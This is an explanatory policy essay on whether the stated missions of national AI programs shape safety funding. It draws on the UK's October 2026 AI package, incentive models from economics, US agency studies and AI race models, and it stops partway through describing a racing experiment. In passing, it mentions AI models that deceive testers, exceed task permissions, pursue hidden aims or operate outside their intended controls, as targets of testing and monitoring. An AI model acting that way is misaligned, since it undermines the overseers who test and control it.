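# How the stated mission of national AI programs shapes investment in safety

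## What a national AI mission is and how safety spending is counted

A national AI program is the set of plans, budgets and public bodies a government uses to promote, buy or regulate artificial intelligence. Canada published what is widely regarded as the first national AI strategy in 2017, and dozens of countries have followed. Governments' stated goals include military strength, independence from foreign suppliers, economic growth, and better hospitals and schools, and many governments pursue all of these. Some also fund AI safety, meaning work that finds, measures or reduces harm from AI systems.

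People disagree about whether a program's stated mission affects its safety spending. Some think officials fund what the mission names, so safety gets money only if it is written into the mission. People who worry about an arms race expect a goal of national power to push safety aside, while others reply that armies and intelligence agencies care a great deal about preventing failures and leaks, and have the money to act on it. Others think mission statements are mostly talk, and that budgets depend on last year's budget and the latest scare. Some also worry that a vague mission ("lead the world in AI") leaves nobody responsible for the dull work of testing.

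This disagreement is partly about how governments behave and partly about how safety spending is counted. In October 2026 the British government announced a package of AI spending. One careful reader could report that 19% of it went to safety and another 67%, and both calculations would be correct. Comparisons between countries are therefore only worth making once the terms are carefully defined.

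### Missions, strategies and mission-oriented programs

A stated mission is the purpose a government gives for a program in its founding or governing documents, such as a statute, an executive order, a strategy, or the text that accompanies a budget. Ministers may keep other motives out of these documents, and civil servants may end up using the money for something else.

The usual place to look for a stated mission is a national AI strategy. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) defines this as a document that is strictly about AI and covers the whole country. The definition includes plans with other titles, such as "action plan" or "policy framework". It excludes digital strategies with a chapter on AI, and strategies for a single sector or ministry, such as the one for Canada's armed forces. The paper counts 95 countries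 with a published strategy at the end of 2025.

"Mission-oriented program" is a stricter term from innovation policy. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, uses it only for a co-ordinated package of measures that mobilises science and technology toward "well-defined objectives related to a societal challenge, within a defined time frame". The standard example is the Apollo program, which aimed to land a man on the Moon and return him safely by the end of the 1960s. According to the OECD's *Framing missions to set them on the right course*, the approach is generally unsuited to purely economic objectives or to broad improvements such as strengthening the research system.

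Much of what is called an AI mission would fail that standard. Rachel Reeves, then Britain's Chancellor (finance minister), promised a plan for "the fastest AI adoption in the G7", according to the UK government's *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic big choices*. That goal is roughly measurable, but the measure is economic and her wording sets no deadline. The one-year review of the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* includes a commitment with a number and a date, to expand the country's computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. But computing capacity is a means to some other end, which the target doesn't specify.

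### Three families of goal

The goals that governments state fall roughly into three families.

- **National power** covers military and intelligence uses, protection from hostile states, and freedom from dependence on foreign technology.
- **Competitiveness** covers growth, productivity, exports, and a leading place for the country's firms and laboratories.
- **Welfare** covers public services, health, jobs and rights.

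Officials in each family of missions have a different idea of what could go wrong. A defence official is likely to think first of an enemy who steals or misuses a model. An economics ministry will worry that customers and firms won't trust the product enough to adopt it, and a health ministry that a system will misread scans. All of them might call the remedy "safety" but pay for quite different things.

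Competitiveness is the most common of the three in published strategies. Faveri and Bhasin read 74 public, English-language strategies and marked each goal as present or absent. Becoming an AI leader is a goal in 59 of them and building national capacity in 61, while human rights are a goal in 23 and national security in 15. The security figure probably understates how much governments care about security, since many of them put such aims in separate defence documents, which the definition leaves out. Faveri and Bhasin also raise this possibility. Marking a goal as present doesn't show how much weight or money it gets.

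Most programs mix the families, sometimes within a sentence. John Healey, the Chancellor who announced the October 2026 package, described an approach to AI that would not leave workers behind, defend the national interest and spread growth across the country. The science department DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* describes AI as a source of both economic and strategic strength. Twelve days before Healey's announcement, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) presented measures purely as protection. Britain could be labelled a "competitiveness" country or a "security" country, depending on the document chosen, so it is risky to compare budgets across countries sorted by mission unless the sorting rule is explicit.

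### What safety money can buy

A government with money for AI safety has four main things to spend it on.

**Testing models**, which specialists call evaluation, involves giving a model tasks that would matter if it could do them, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in real software, and recording how far it gets. Testers also look for unwanted behaviour, such as deceiving the user or exceeding the permissions of a task, and try to get past the developer's safeguards. Testing produces information, which improves safety only when a developer, a minister or a customer acts on it.

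**Research on safe design** covers ways to build models that do what their developers intend and to limit the damage when they don't. It includes work on training methods, interpreting what happens inside a model, and monitoring AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Companies and universities do much of this work, so governments often support it with grants or computing time.

**Standards** are agreed procedures for testing, reporting and secure deployment. They are cheap, because the main cost is the time of the people who write them. A budget share therefore tends to understate how much a government does on standards.

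**Defence against misuse** is spending to protect potential targets, on the assumption that somebody will get hold of a capable model and try to do harm with it. It includes fixing the software that runs power stations, watching for unusual disease outbreaks, and developing vaccines. Laboratories and national infrastructure cost far more than a team of testers, so this category tends to make up most of any total that includes it.

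A government testing institute combines several of these jobs. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes Britain's AI Security Institute (the UK institute) as a directorate of the science department that studies the capabilities and effects of advanced AI and develops and tests ways to reduce its risks. The Treasury also credits it with developing technical standards. The United States has a counterpart in its Commerce Department. An institute of this kind employs the specialists, builds the test software and obtains the computing power, so its budget is a convenient proxy for what a government spends on examining AI systems themselves, though research councils and defence laboratories may do similar work under other names.

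### Level, share and kind

A government's investment in safety can be described by its level (the sum of money), its share (that sum as a fraction of the AI program) or its kind (the type of work it pays for). These don't always change together. Suppose a government doubles its AI program from £1 billion to £2 billion and raises safety spending within it from £50 million to £80 million. The level rises by 60% but the share falls from 5% to 4%, so a minister would quote the level and a critic the share. If the extra £30 million all goes to protecting hospital networks, funding for testing models stays the same.

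The level of safety spending is a better guide than its share of the total to whether a testing team can do its job. The cost of testing depends on how many models come out and how capable they are, and hardly at all on how much the government spends on chip factories. The share is a better measure of priorities, provided the total is a sensible one. Money is an incomplete measure of either, because an institute with a generous budget may still fail to hire people or get access to the models it wants to test.

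Funding figures can also refer to money at different stages. An announced sum is a minister's promise. An authorized sum is one that a law permits the government to spend. In the United States, spending also requires an appropriation, which provides the money, and Congress can authorize a sum without ever appropriating it. Spent money appears in the accounts afterwards, often years later and with less press coverage. When an announcement says "up to", the figure is a maximum, and the final sum can be much lower.

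Multi-year totals can make a country's annual spending look larger than it is. In a memorandum to Parliament, for example, DSIT lists an investment, unrelated to AI, of up to £520 million, of which £70 million falls in 2025-26. Comparing the full figure with another country's annual budget would overstate that year's spending more than sevenfold.

Governments also announce the same money more than once. In November 2025, the trade association techUK's *UK Government launches ‘AI for Science Strategy’* (2025) reported that the strategy's funding of up to £137 million came out of an existing £2 billion AI investment. Sources differ on what the £2 billion is for. Civil Service World describes it as money to carry out the whole AI Opportunities Action Plan, including £240 million for the UK institute, while the government's own review of the plan lists £2 billion as the commitment for computing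 capacity. Adding these two figures would probably count the same money twice, since Highways Magazine reports a single £2 billion allocation for 2026-27 to 2029-30 that covers the computing expansion along with other things.

### A worked example: the British package of October 2026

On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, the Treasury set out its plans for AI. It gave a list of items and no grand total. The total comes from EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026), which adds up the separate lines:

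| Item | £ million | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | 165 | A £100m laboratory that uses AI against biological threats; £65m for tracking pathogens and developing countermeasures |
| AI Security Institute | 120 | Testing of AI systems, research, technical standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | 70 | AI tools that look for weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy |
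| National Cyber Shield | 60 | AI agents for cyber defence, including a £25m challenge fund |
| *Security items together* | *415* | |
| Sovereign AI Fund | 60 | Investment in British AI companies |
| Research and procurement | 60 | A scheme run under the same Sovereign AI label |
| Local partnerships | 30 | Support for local businesses and AI skills |
| AI Economics Institute | 23 | Three years of funding |
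| Chip design academy | 18 | Training in chip design |
| AI challenge prize | 15 | A prize |
| *Other items together* | *206* | |
| **Total** | **621** | |

The figures largely match the government's own. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives the same four security sums and the same £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, a total of £475 million. *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026) cites three more sums from the Treasury's announcement: £60 million for procurement, £30 million for local partnerships and £18 million for the chip academy. These bring the total to £583 million. The remaining £38 million, for the economics institute and the prize, comes only from EconoTimes. Excluding it would change the shares below by only a few points.

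The Treasury also promised £10 million a year for research on how AI will change jobs. EconoTimes mentions this money but does not include it in the total. It may overlap with the economics institute. Adding three years of this funding would raise the total to £651 million.

Safety's share is 19% (120 out of 621) if only the UK institute is counted, and 67% (415 out of 621) if all four security items are. Black Country Radio's *UK pledges to spend £600m to defend against AI health and security* (2026) treats the entire package, including the chip academy, as defence against threats from AI. Counting everything is a mistake, but it is harder to say whether 19% or 67% is the better figure.

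The problem with the 67% figure is that much of the money goes to using AI against other dangers. The clearest example is the biosecurity laboratory. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) gives its mission as strengthening biosecurity "by harnessing frontier AI", and its initial work is to detect biological threats earlier and speed up vaccines and treatments. None of these tasks would make an AI model safer, and a natural flu outbreak would justify them as well as an attack aided by a chatbot would. The two cyber items are similar, since they use AI to find and fix weaknesses that human hackers were exploiting long before language models existed. A rough test is whether the spending would still be useful if no AI system ever misbehaved or helped an attacker. Spending on the laboratory and the cyber centres would be, but spending on the UK institute mostly would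 not.

A count of safety spending that excludes all of the £295 million for biosecurity and cyber defence is arguably too strict, because some of that money reduces harm from AI. The Cabinet Office says that more capable AI could lower the barriers to biological harm, and it expects the laboratory's research to help against risks that AI makes possible. A government can't control which models its enemies run, so a faster vaccine may protect it more than another round of model tests. Nobody has published a way to split the money, so it is sensible to give two labelled percentages: 19% for work on AI systems themselves, and 67% with national defences that AI may make more necessary included.

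The package also included up to £200 million from two AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, which the table leaves out. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, notes that the companies are giving credits and model access instead of cash. Credits are vouchers for a company's own service. The company sets their price, which may be much higher than its real cost, and the laboratory can't use them to pay salaries or buy equipment. Anthropic's half is also a maximum. Including the £200 million would raise the broad share to 75% and lower the narrow share to 15%, even though government spending would not change.

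HM Treasury opens its list of security items by arguing that Britain will get the benefits of AI only if its infrastructure, services and businesses can withstand the threats, and that managing those threats will give investors confidence. A government can therefore justify spending on protection as a way to promote economic growth, and someone who searched its mission only for the word "safety" would miss this. We can't tell from one package whether the growth argument is why so much of the money went to infrastructure and so little to testing models.

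*Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) updates the total to more than £700 million, adding £24 million for cyber security in public services and £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls. The unit belongs in the narrow count because it deals directly with misbehaving AI. The known items now add up to £685 million, of which the narrow count includes £160 million (23%) and the broad count £479 million (70%). The jobs research might account for the rest of the reported total, but this is a guess.

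These percentages are shares of a package of new money, not of Britain's whole AI budget. The £2 billion from the 2025 Spending Review was already in place, and the UK institute's £240 million was 12% of it. If the October money comes on top with no overlap, the institute has £360 million out of roughly £2.6 billion, or 14%. That total still excludes military AI and most ordinary research grants. The Treasury also did not say over how many years the institute would receive the extra £120 million. Spread over two years, it would double the institute's average annual funding under the Spending Review from £60 million to £120 million, while over four years it would increase that funding by half.

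## The view that safety is funded only when the mission names it

On this view, the wording of an AI program's mission largely determines which work gets funded. Officials request funds for work that serves the stated goal, and ministers and legislators approve the requests they can connect to it. If a government promises the fastest AI adoption in the G7 and doesn't mention safety, its model testers have nothing in the mission to cite when money is tight.

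Some supporters of this view claim only that naming safety in the mission raises its funding, while others claim that safety gets next to nothing unless the mission names it. Both claims draw on the case for mission-oriented policy and on two economic models of how people divide their effort.

### The argument for missions

The economist Mariana Mazzucato is the best-known advocate of mission-oriented policy. The OECD's *Forging New Frontiers in Mission‑Oriented Innovation Policies* credits her with drawing public attention to the idea, including at the highest levels of government. According to the report, governments hope a mission will give businesses and researchers a stable signal about what the state will support, concentrate money otherwise scattered across fields and departments, and discourage ministries from duplicating or contradicting each other's work. They also hope that setting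 targets for effects in the world, not just research results, will let politicians and citizens see whether the mission is succeeding.

These benefits put work outside the goal at a disadvantage. Money spent on the goal is not available for other work, and companies that treat the mission as a signal will hire for the goal too. Journalists will be able to check in 2030 whether Britain met its target for computing capacity, but they will have no comparable figure for model testing. Supporters of the naming view conclude that the mission should name safety as a separate goal, with a minister who would be embarrassed by failure.

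The OECD's list is weak evidence that any of this happens, because the OECD calls it a "wish list" and says that missions have not yet had time to prove their effectiveness. The OECD also puts less weight on the goal than the naming view does. It considers clear, specific goals with deadlines important, but calls agreed plans that guide the participants and align their investments "even more critical". A sentence about safety in a preamble, without a plan or funding, would not meet that standard.

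The list also doesn't show that work outside the goal loses funding. A government might fund its mission generously and leave other funding unchanged. Anyone who holds the naming view needs some reason to think that rewarding one kind of work reduces another.

### When one task is easier to measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) provide such a reason in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, starting from a dispute over whether to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Opponents argued that teachers would then drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear expression, which the tests didn't measure.

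In their model, an agent (the teacher) divides effort among several tasks for a principal (the school). The principal can't observe effort and has to pay according to imperfect measures of the results. If the tasks compete for the agent's time, a higher reward for the measured task reduces effort on the unmeasured one. A principal who can't measure the second task at all can encourage it through pay only by rewarding the first task less. In some cases the best contract is a flat salary, even when good measures of the first task exist. One of their examples is a building contractor whose punctuality is easy to check but whose attention to detail isn't. If the homeowner cares enough about the detail, the contract should offer no bonus for finishing on time.

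AI programs seem to have the same imbalance. Officials can count chips installed, data centres opened and firms using AI. They can also count safety tests, but nobody can easily tell whether the tests prevented an accident or whether none would have happened anyway.

Governments seldom pay agencies by results, but they can reward and punish them in other ways. Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, notes that the US Congress can raise or cut an agency's budget, change its jurisdiction, or summon its head to an unpleasant hearing. The president can block its initiatives and remove political appointees. These tools are cruder than a bonus, and using them takes up politicians' time.

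A small example shows how strong the effect can be. The numbers are an illustration and don't describe any real agency. An official puts effort *a* into capability and effort *b* into safety, and receives a reward of *w_a* for each unit of the first and *w_b* for each unit of the second. The personal cost of this effort is

½*a*² + ½*b*² + *kab*.

*Career Concerns, Monetary Incentives and Job Design* (Kaarbøe and Olsen, 2004) uses the same cost function for workers such as doctors, who can treat more patients or spend longer with each. The number *k* measures how much the two tasks compete. At zero they don't interfere with each other, while near one, effort on either task makes further effort on the other almost as hard as further effort on the same task.

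The official chooses *a* and *b* to make total reward minus cost as large as possible. At the best choice, a little more effort on either task costs exactly what it earns:

*w_a* = *a* + *kb* and *w_b* = *b* + *ka*.

Solving the two equations gives

*a* = (*w_a* − *k*·*w_b*)/(1 − *k*²) and *b* = (*w_b* − *k*·*w_a*)/(1 − *k*²).

Now set *k* at 0.5, hold the reward for safety at 0.6, and raise only the reward for capability:

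| Reward for capability | Effort on capability | Effort on safety | Safety's share of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 29% |
| 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 13% |
| 1.2 | 1.20 | 0 | 0% |

Safety work stopped in this example because the official's time became more valuable elsewhere, even though nobody reduced the reward for safety. In the last row, the first bit of safety effort would cost 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, the same amount it would earn. Total effort rose by half over the same range, so an outsider might think the agency was doing better.

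The principal can reverse the loss by raising the safety reward, *w_b*, but this reduces capability effort. With the capability reward at 1.0, raising *w_b* from 0.6 to 0.8 brings safety effort back to 0.40 and lowers capability effort from 0.93 to 0.80. Naming safety in the mission is an attempt to raise *w_b*. It works only if somebody can tell good safety work from bad and is willing to reward the good work.

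The incentive to work on safety need not come from the minister. In Kaarbøe and Olsen's model, the employer can't write quality into a contract, but outside employers can observe it, and a good reputation leads to better offers. When the worker has no future job to think about, effort on quality falls to zero. The opinion of other researchers could similarly motivate AI testers, even if their own department ignored them.

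The result depends heavily on *k*. If *k* is zero, safety effort stays at 0.6 however large the reward for capability becomes. An agency that can hire separate testers may be close to this case, since different people would buy the chips and test models for dangerous abilities. The two teams might still compete for computing power, scarce specialists and the minister's attention.

*k* can also be negative, meaning that work on one task makes the other easier. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that if teaching basic skills makes higher ones easier to teach, rewarding the basic skills becomes more attractive. With *k* at −0.5, raising the capability reward from 0.6 to 1.0 increases safety effort from 1.20 to 1.47. The British Treasury's argument that security spending reassures investors amounts to a claim that *k* is negative. Much of the argument over whether a growth mission reduces investment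 in safety is therefore about the sign of *k*, which probably differs between kinds of safety. Protecting a power grid from hackers plausibly helps growth. Checking whether a model deceives its testers may delay its release, and the benefit is hard to see until something goes wrong.

Another problem with the strong version of the view is that people do some work without being rewarded for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that workers enjoy their jobs up to a point, and that teachers teach some higher skills without a financial incentive. Many people who choose to test AI models for a living presumably care about the result. That kind of motivation can sustain a task the mission doesn't name, though computing power still requires funding.

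### Officials who work for their reputation

Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, argues that civil servants, most of whom earn a fixed salary, work hard because they want promotion, re-election or a good job elsewhere, all of which depend on their reputation. He then uses joint work with Mathias Dewatripont to explain what a mission adds.

The starting point is a model by Holmström, in which an official's result equals talent plus effort. Future employers see the result but can't separate talent from effort. A better result makes the official look more talented, so the official works. Employers expect this effort and allow for it when they judge the result, so an official who slacked off would look less talented than the rest.

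Tirole makes one change, which is to multiply talent by effort instead of adding them. A result on a neglected task now reveals nothing about talent, because a brilliant lawyer who never works on a case achieves as little as a mediocre one who never works on it. This makes expectations self-fulfilling. If employers believe that officials ignore a task, they draw no conclusions from the results, and officials gain nothing by trying. If employers believe that officials take the task seriously, they read the results as a sign of talent, and trying pays. In that second case effort settles at the level *e* where

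*e*·*g*′(*e*) = *δθ*.

Here *g*′(*e*) is the burden of a little more effort, *δ* is the weight the official gives to the future, and *θ* is the average level of talent. The same official on the same salary might do this much work or none, depending on what other people focus on.

People with two tasks may settle on one and neglect the other. Tirole's example is a student who can study mathematics or Latin. If universities select on mathematics grades, students neglect Latin. Latin grades are then a poor measure of ability, so the universities are right to ignore them. A mission can determine which task is chosen by making clear to officials and the people who judge them which one counts. A law or a forceful boss can also do this.

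Naming a task in the mission helps that task at the expense of the others. Tirole quotes the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who wrote that an agency with a strong mission gives "perfunctory attention, if any at all" to tasks outside it. Wilson's examples from safety and security include diplomats who take little interest in guarding embassies and CIA intelligence officers who worry less than they should about enemy spies. Under the naming view, the same reasoning applies to AI, so ambitious officials will avoid safety work if they can't build a career on it.

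A "fuzzy" mission causes a different problem. Each official still concentrates on one task, but outsiders don't know which. Suppose half the officials in an AI agency concentrate on promoting adoption and half on testing models. One of them produces excellent tests and a poor adoption record. Observers suspect that she concentrated on testing but can't be sure, so they give her only part of the credit. If her tests had been poor, they would have blamed her only partly, since she might have been busy with adoption. Because officials' reputations depend less on their results, they have less reason to work hard on either task.

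Tirole drew this conclusion from the examples he and Dewatripont had worked out by 1993. In *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1998) also find, using a fuller model, that having several missions weakens officials' incentives and that uncertainty about which mission they are pursuing weakens them further.

In the multitask model, a vague mission can protect safety because an agency with no clear capability target has less reason to neglect other work, whereas in the reputation model vagueness reduces effort on every task, including safety. The illustration above can combine the two effects. With a clear capability mission (rewards of 1.0 for capability and 0.6 for safety), safety effort was 0.13. If a vague mission lowered both rewards to 0.3, safety effort would rise to 0.20. Both rewards would have to fall below 0.2 before safety effort was lower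 than under the clear mission. It is therefore misleading to treat "vague" and "silent about safety" as the same fault, since testing may do better under a vague mission than under a precise one that counts only data centres.

Adding safety to a mission doesn't guarantee that officials will divide their effort sensibly. Tirole describes a case in which less able officials fail at both tasks whatever they do. One success is then enough to prove talent, so able officials put all their effort into a single task. In another of his examples, officials can split their effort evenly, but the split is unstable because a slight personal preference for one task leads an official to work only on that task.

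This literature tends to favour separate jobs as the solution. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, and Dewatripont and colleagues find that specialisation strengthens officials' incentives. Kaarbøe and Olsen are more cautious, because sole responsibility for a task can make career incentives too strong. For AI, this is an argument for a testing institute with safety as its only mission. But the trade-off between capability and safety would then fall to the ministers who divide the money between the testing institute and the chip program.

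### Evidence from American agencies

Both models are about individuals, and it takes some faith to apply them to whole government agencies. Researchers in public administration have looked at agencies directly by measuring how vague their goals are. Lee (2006), in *The Political Environment of Public Organizations*, describes three measures that Young Han Chun and Hal Rainey developed for US federal agencies:

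- Directive ambiguity is the room that a mission leaves for deciding what to do. The measure is the number of pages of rules an agency has written for each page of law it administers, on the theory that vague laws need more filling in.
- Evaluative ambiguity is the room for deciding whether the agency is succeeding. The measure is the percentage of its performance indicators that are subjective or count work done instead of results.
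- Priority ambiguity is the difficulty of deciding which goals come first. The measure combines the number of long-term goals with the number of annual targets.

A mission to "lead the world in AI" would probably do badly on the first two. Officials can't tell from it what to do, and a country can lead in research papers while trailing in chips.

In *Goal ambiguity and organizational performance in US federal agencies* (2005), Chun and Rainey compared these measures with a survey of federal employees. Agencies with more directive or evaluative ambiguity scored lower on managerial effectiveness, customer service, productivity and quality of work, even after the researchers controlled for many other differences. Agencies with more priority ambiguity also scored lower on managerial effectiveness.

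This fits the fuzzy-mission model, but it is only a correlation, and some jobs, such as diplomacy, may be both hard to define and hard to do well. The study also measured performance as reported by employees, not how much money each task received. It therefore provides some evidence that vague goals go with weaker work, but no direct evidence that they leave safety underfunded.

Adding a safety goal to a long list increases priority ambiguity by Chun and Rainey's measure. The addition may still be worthwhile if the new goal is precise, since directive and evaluative ambiguity were more broadly linked to poor performance than priority ambiguity was.

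Biber's work on agencies with several goals is closer to the dispute over AI. He argues that agencies tend to underperform on goals that are hard to measure and conflict with more measurable ones. Many agencies have such conflicting goals. The Food and Drug Administration has to keep unsafe drugs off the market and also approve good ones quickly. Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration to encourage both civil aviation and air safety.

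His main case is the US Forest Service, which began with a mandate to protect watersheds and supply timber. In 1960 Congress added wildlife and recreation to its purposes, and in 1976 it required the service to maintain a diversity of plants and animals. Logging in the national forests still reached record levels in the 1980s. Biologists had been raising concerns about the spotted owl since the 1970s, but the service was slow to collect information about it. In a 1990 survey, the service's employees said it concentrated heavily on timber.

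Biber attributes such patterns partly to measurement, since logs are easier to count than owls, and partly to the habits and training of an agency's staff. He acknowledges that pressure for more timber from President Reagan and the congressional appropriations committees, who controlled the budget, was another cause. Either way, naming wildlife in the law was not enough to make the agency pursue that goal. This weakens the practical advice that people usually draw from the claim that safety is funded *only* when the mission names it, but it doesn't refute the claim, because a condition can be necessary without being sufficient.

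### Gaming, paperwork and political agreement

Critics of this view can also argue that naming a goal will do harm. One worry is gaming, where people improve a measure without improving what it stands for. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving her pupils test answers to improve her own performance rating. Similarly, if ministers judged a testing institute by the number of models it tested, it could run short, easy tests on a great many models.

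Supporters can reply that a mission may name safety without setting a numerical target, and that a steady budget is better than a bonus for work that is hard to measure. But the argument for missions relied on failure being visible, and much of that advantage is lost when progress towards the goal can't be measured. Publishing the tests for outside specialists to criticise might recover some of it, because the testers' reputations would then depend on the quality of their work.

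Another worry is that separate safety duties will mostly produce paperwork. Biber compares several ways to protect a neglected goal, from letting a second agency comment on the first agency's decisions to letting it block them. Stronger powers better secure minimum compliance, but they lead to more litigation and other costs. Measurement can also be expensive, and in the mid-1980s one researcher estimated that tracking a single bird species in one national forest could cost more than $1 million a year. Tirole cites an estimate that American weapons program managers spend 30 to 50% of their time defending their projects within the Defense Department and Congress.

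Budgets can be misleading evidence for the view that safety is funded only when the mission names it. Compliance staff and reports usually count as safety spending, so a new safety duty could increase that spending and its share of the budget without making any AI system safer.

The hardest objection to answer is that a vague goal may be the only one politicians can agree on. The 1960 forestry law directed the Forest Service to manage its land to meet the needs of the American people, a goal that loggers and hikers could both support. Lee's own study of 115 federal agencies found that those which received more attention from Congress, the president and the media tended to have less clear priorities and less clear ways to judge their progress. Political bargaining could explain this pattern, although controversial work might attract attention and, for separate reasons, be hard to set clear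 goals for. Boards, fixed terms and required qualifications for agency heads weakened the link between congressional attention and unclear priorities, but not the link with presidential attention.

AI now attracts a great deal of political attention, so from Lee's result we would expect AI missions to be vague. Pressing for precision could also backfire, because ministers forced to rank their goals might put safety last, and a legislature that couldn't agree on a ranking might pass nothing. Rainey and Jung's *A conceptual framework for analysis of goal ambiguity in public organizations* reviews good effects of ambiguity as well as bad ones. One good effect for safety could be that officials who care about testing can fund it under a broad heading without first winning an argument about priorities.

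### What the view predicts about budgets

If the naming view is right, programs whose founding documents mention safety should spend a larger share of their money on it than similar programs whose documents don't. That comparison would be weak evidence on its own, because a minister who cares about safety is likely to both write it into the mission and fund it. Changes in spending after a mission is revised are more informative. Safety funding should rise within a budget cycle or two after safety is added to the mission, and fall within a similar period after it is removed.

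The multitask model also predicts that safety's share of a program will fall when the government makes its other goals more specific, even if the wording about safety stays the same. A new target for computing capacity, with a number and a deadline, should have this effect. The amount spent on safety should also fall if safety work competes with other work for the same people, computers or ministerial attention. It may not fall if the program is growing and can hire separate testers.

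If this view is right, the mission would also affect which kinds of safety work get funded. Officials would prefer work that produces countable results or plainly serves the named goal. Under a security mission they would favour cyber defence, and under an economic mission they would favour reliability and customer trust. Research on whether models pursue hidden aims would be hard to fund under either, unless the mission named it or an independent institute had it as a core task.

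The effect of a vague mission is less clear because the two models make different predictions. The reputation model predicts low effort and slow spending across the whole program, which would reduce the amount spent on safety more than safety's share of the budget. If only safety is short of money in a vaguely defined program, officials have more likely settled quietly on some other goal that people outside the agency can see and reward.

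The modest version of the view would be weakened if governments rewrote their missions and the trend in safety budgets didn't change. The strong version would be false if governments regularly paid for substantial testing under missions that never mentioned safety, for instance after a frightening incident.

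## Whether goals of national power starve safety or pay for it

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) has "Winning the Race" in its title and sets global dominance as its main goal. It also gives the US testing center, a small body in the Commerce Department, a long list of models and dangers to examine. On the crowding-out view, a mission to win displaces such safety work, because the work takes time and delay makes winning less likely. The security view is that the same mission leads a state to fund safety work, because it has to know what its own models and its rival's can do in order to win.

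### A race between two teams

Much of the crowding-out view goes back to a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

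A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In a numerical example of the paper's model, two teams have *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Both start at complete safety. If one team reduces its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning instead of losing is worth 1, so the team's expected payoff rises by 0.01. But it also accepts a 1% chance of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers that payoff by 0.005. The team therefore gains overall by reducing its safety, and the other team has the same incentive.

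Both teams keep cutting safety until *s* reaches 0.5. A win is then worth only half as much, because the AI is only half as likely to work. The gain from another small cut has fallen to 0.005, which equals the loss, so the teams stop, leaving a 50% chance of disaster. In general, with *n* teams, *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that number is above 1. If enmity is only 0.5, a team gains 0.005 and loses 0.005 from the first cut, so neither team has a reason to start.

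The outcome is worse when the teams know each other's capabilities. If those are 0.7 and 0.4, and enmity is 1, the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is 0.3, which equals its lead. If it chose 0.4, the weaker team could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.1, and would prefer that small chance of success to losing. When capabilities are random numbers from 0 to 1, the average lead is a third, so the average chance of disaster is 67%.

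The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams, enmity and maximum capability | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The last row describes a technology for which skill matters more than risk-taking. Cutting corners on safety then wins fewer races, so teams do it less.

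A mission to beat a named rival plausibly raises *e*, which makes disaster more likely, but a national program can also change the number of teams. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, quotes a 2024 recommendation to the US Congress for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. Suppose such programs merged five moderately hostile teams (*e* = 0.5) into two bitterly hostile national ones (*e* = 1). With *μ* = 1, the risk of disaster would fall from 60% to 50% if teams knew nothing about capabilities, and from 72% to 67% if each knew only its own. It would stay at about 67% if each knew every team's capability. In this model, national rivalry does the most harm when it leaves the number of teams unchanged.

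The model can't show whether a race starves safety, because the term *c* − *s* already assumes that every unit of precaution reduces speed by one unit. The model also assumes that a disaster harms all teams equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. It includes no governments or budgets, and it can't represent a public laboratory that tests other people's models but builds none of its own.

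### Later models and an experiment

Later work changes some of these assumptions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), careful developers pay a cost and move more slowly, while careless ones run a growing risk of a setback that hurts only themselves. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), people played a similar game in pairs. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. Each Unsafe choice also raised the player's chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

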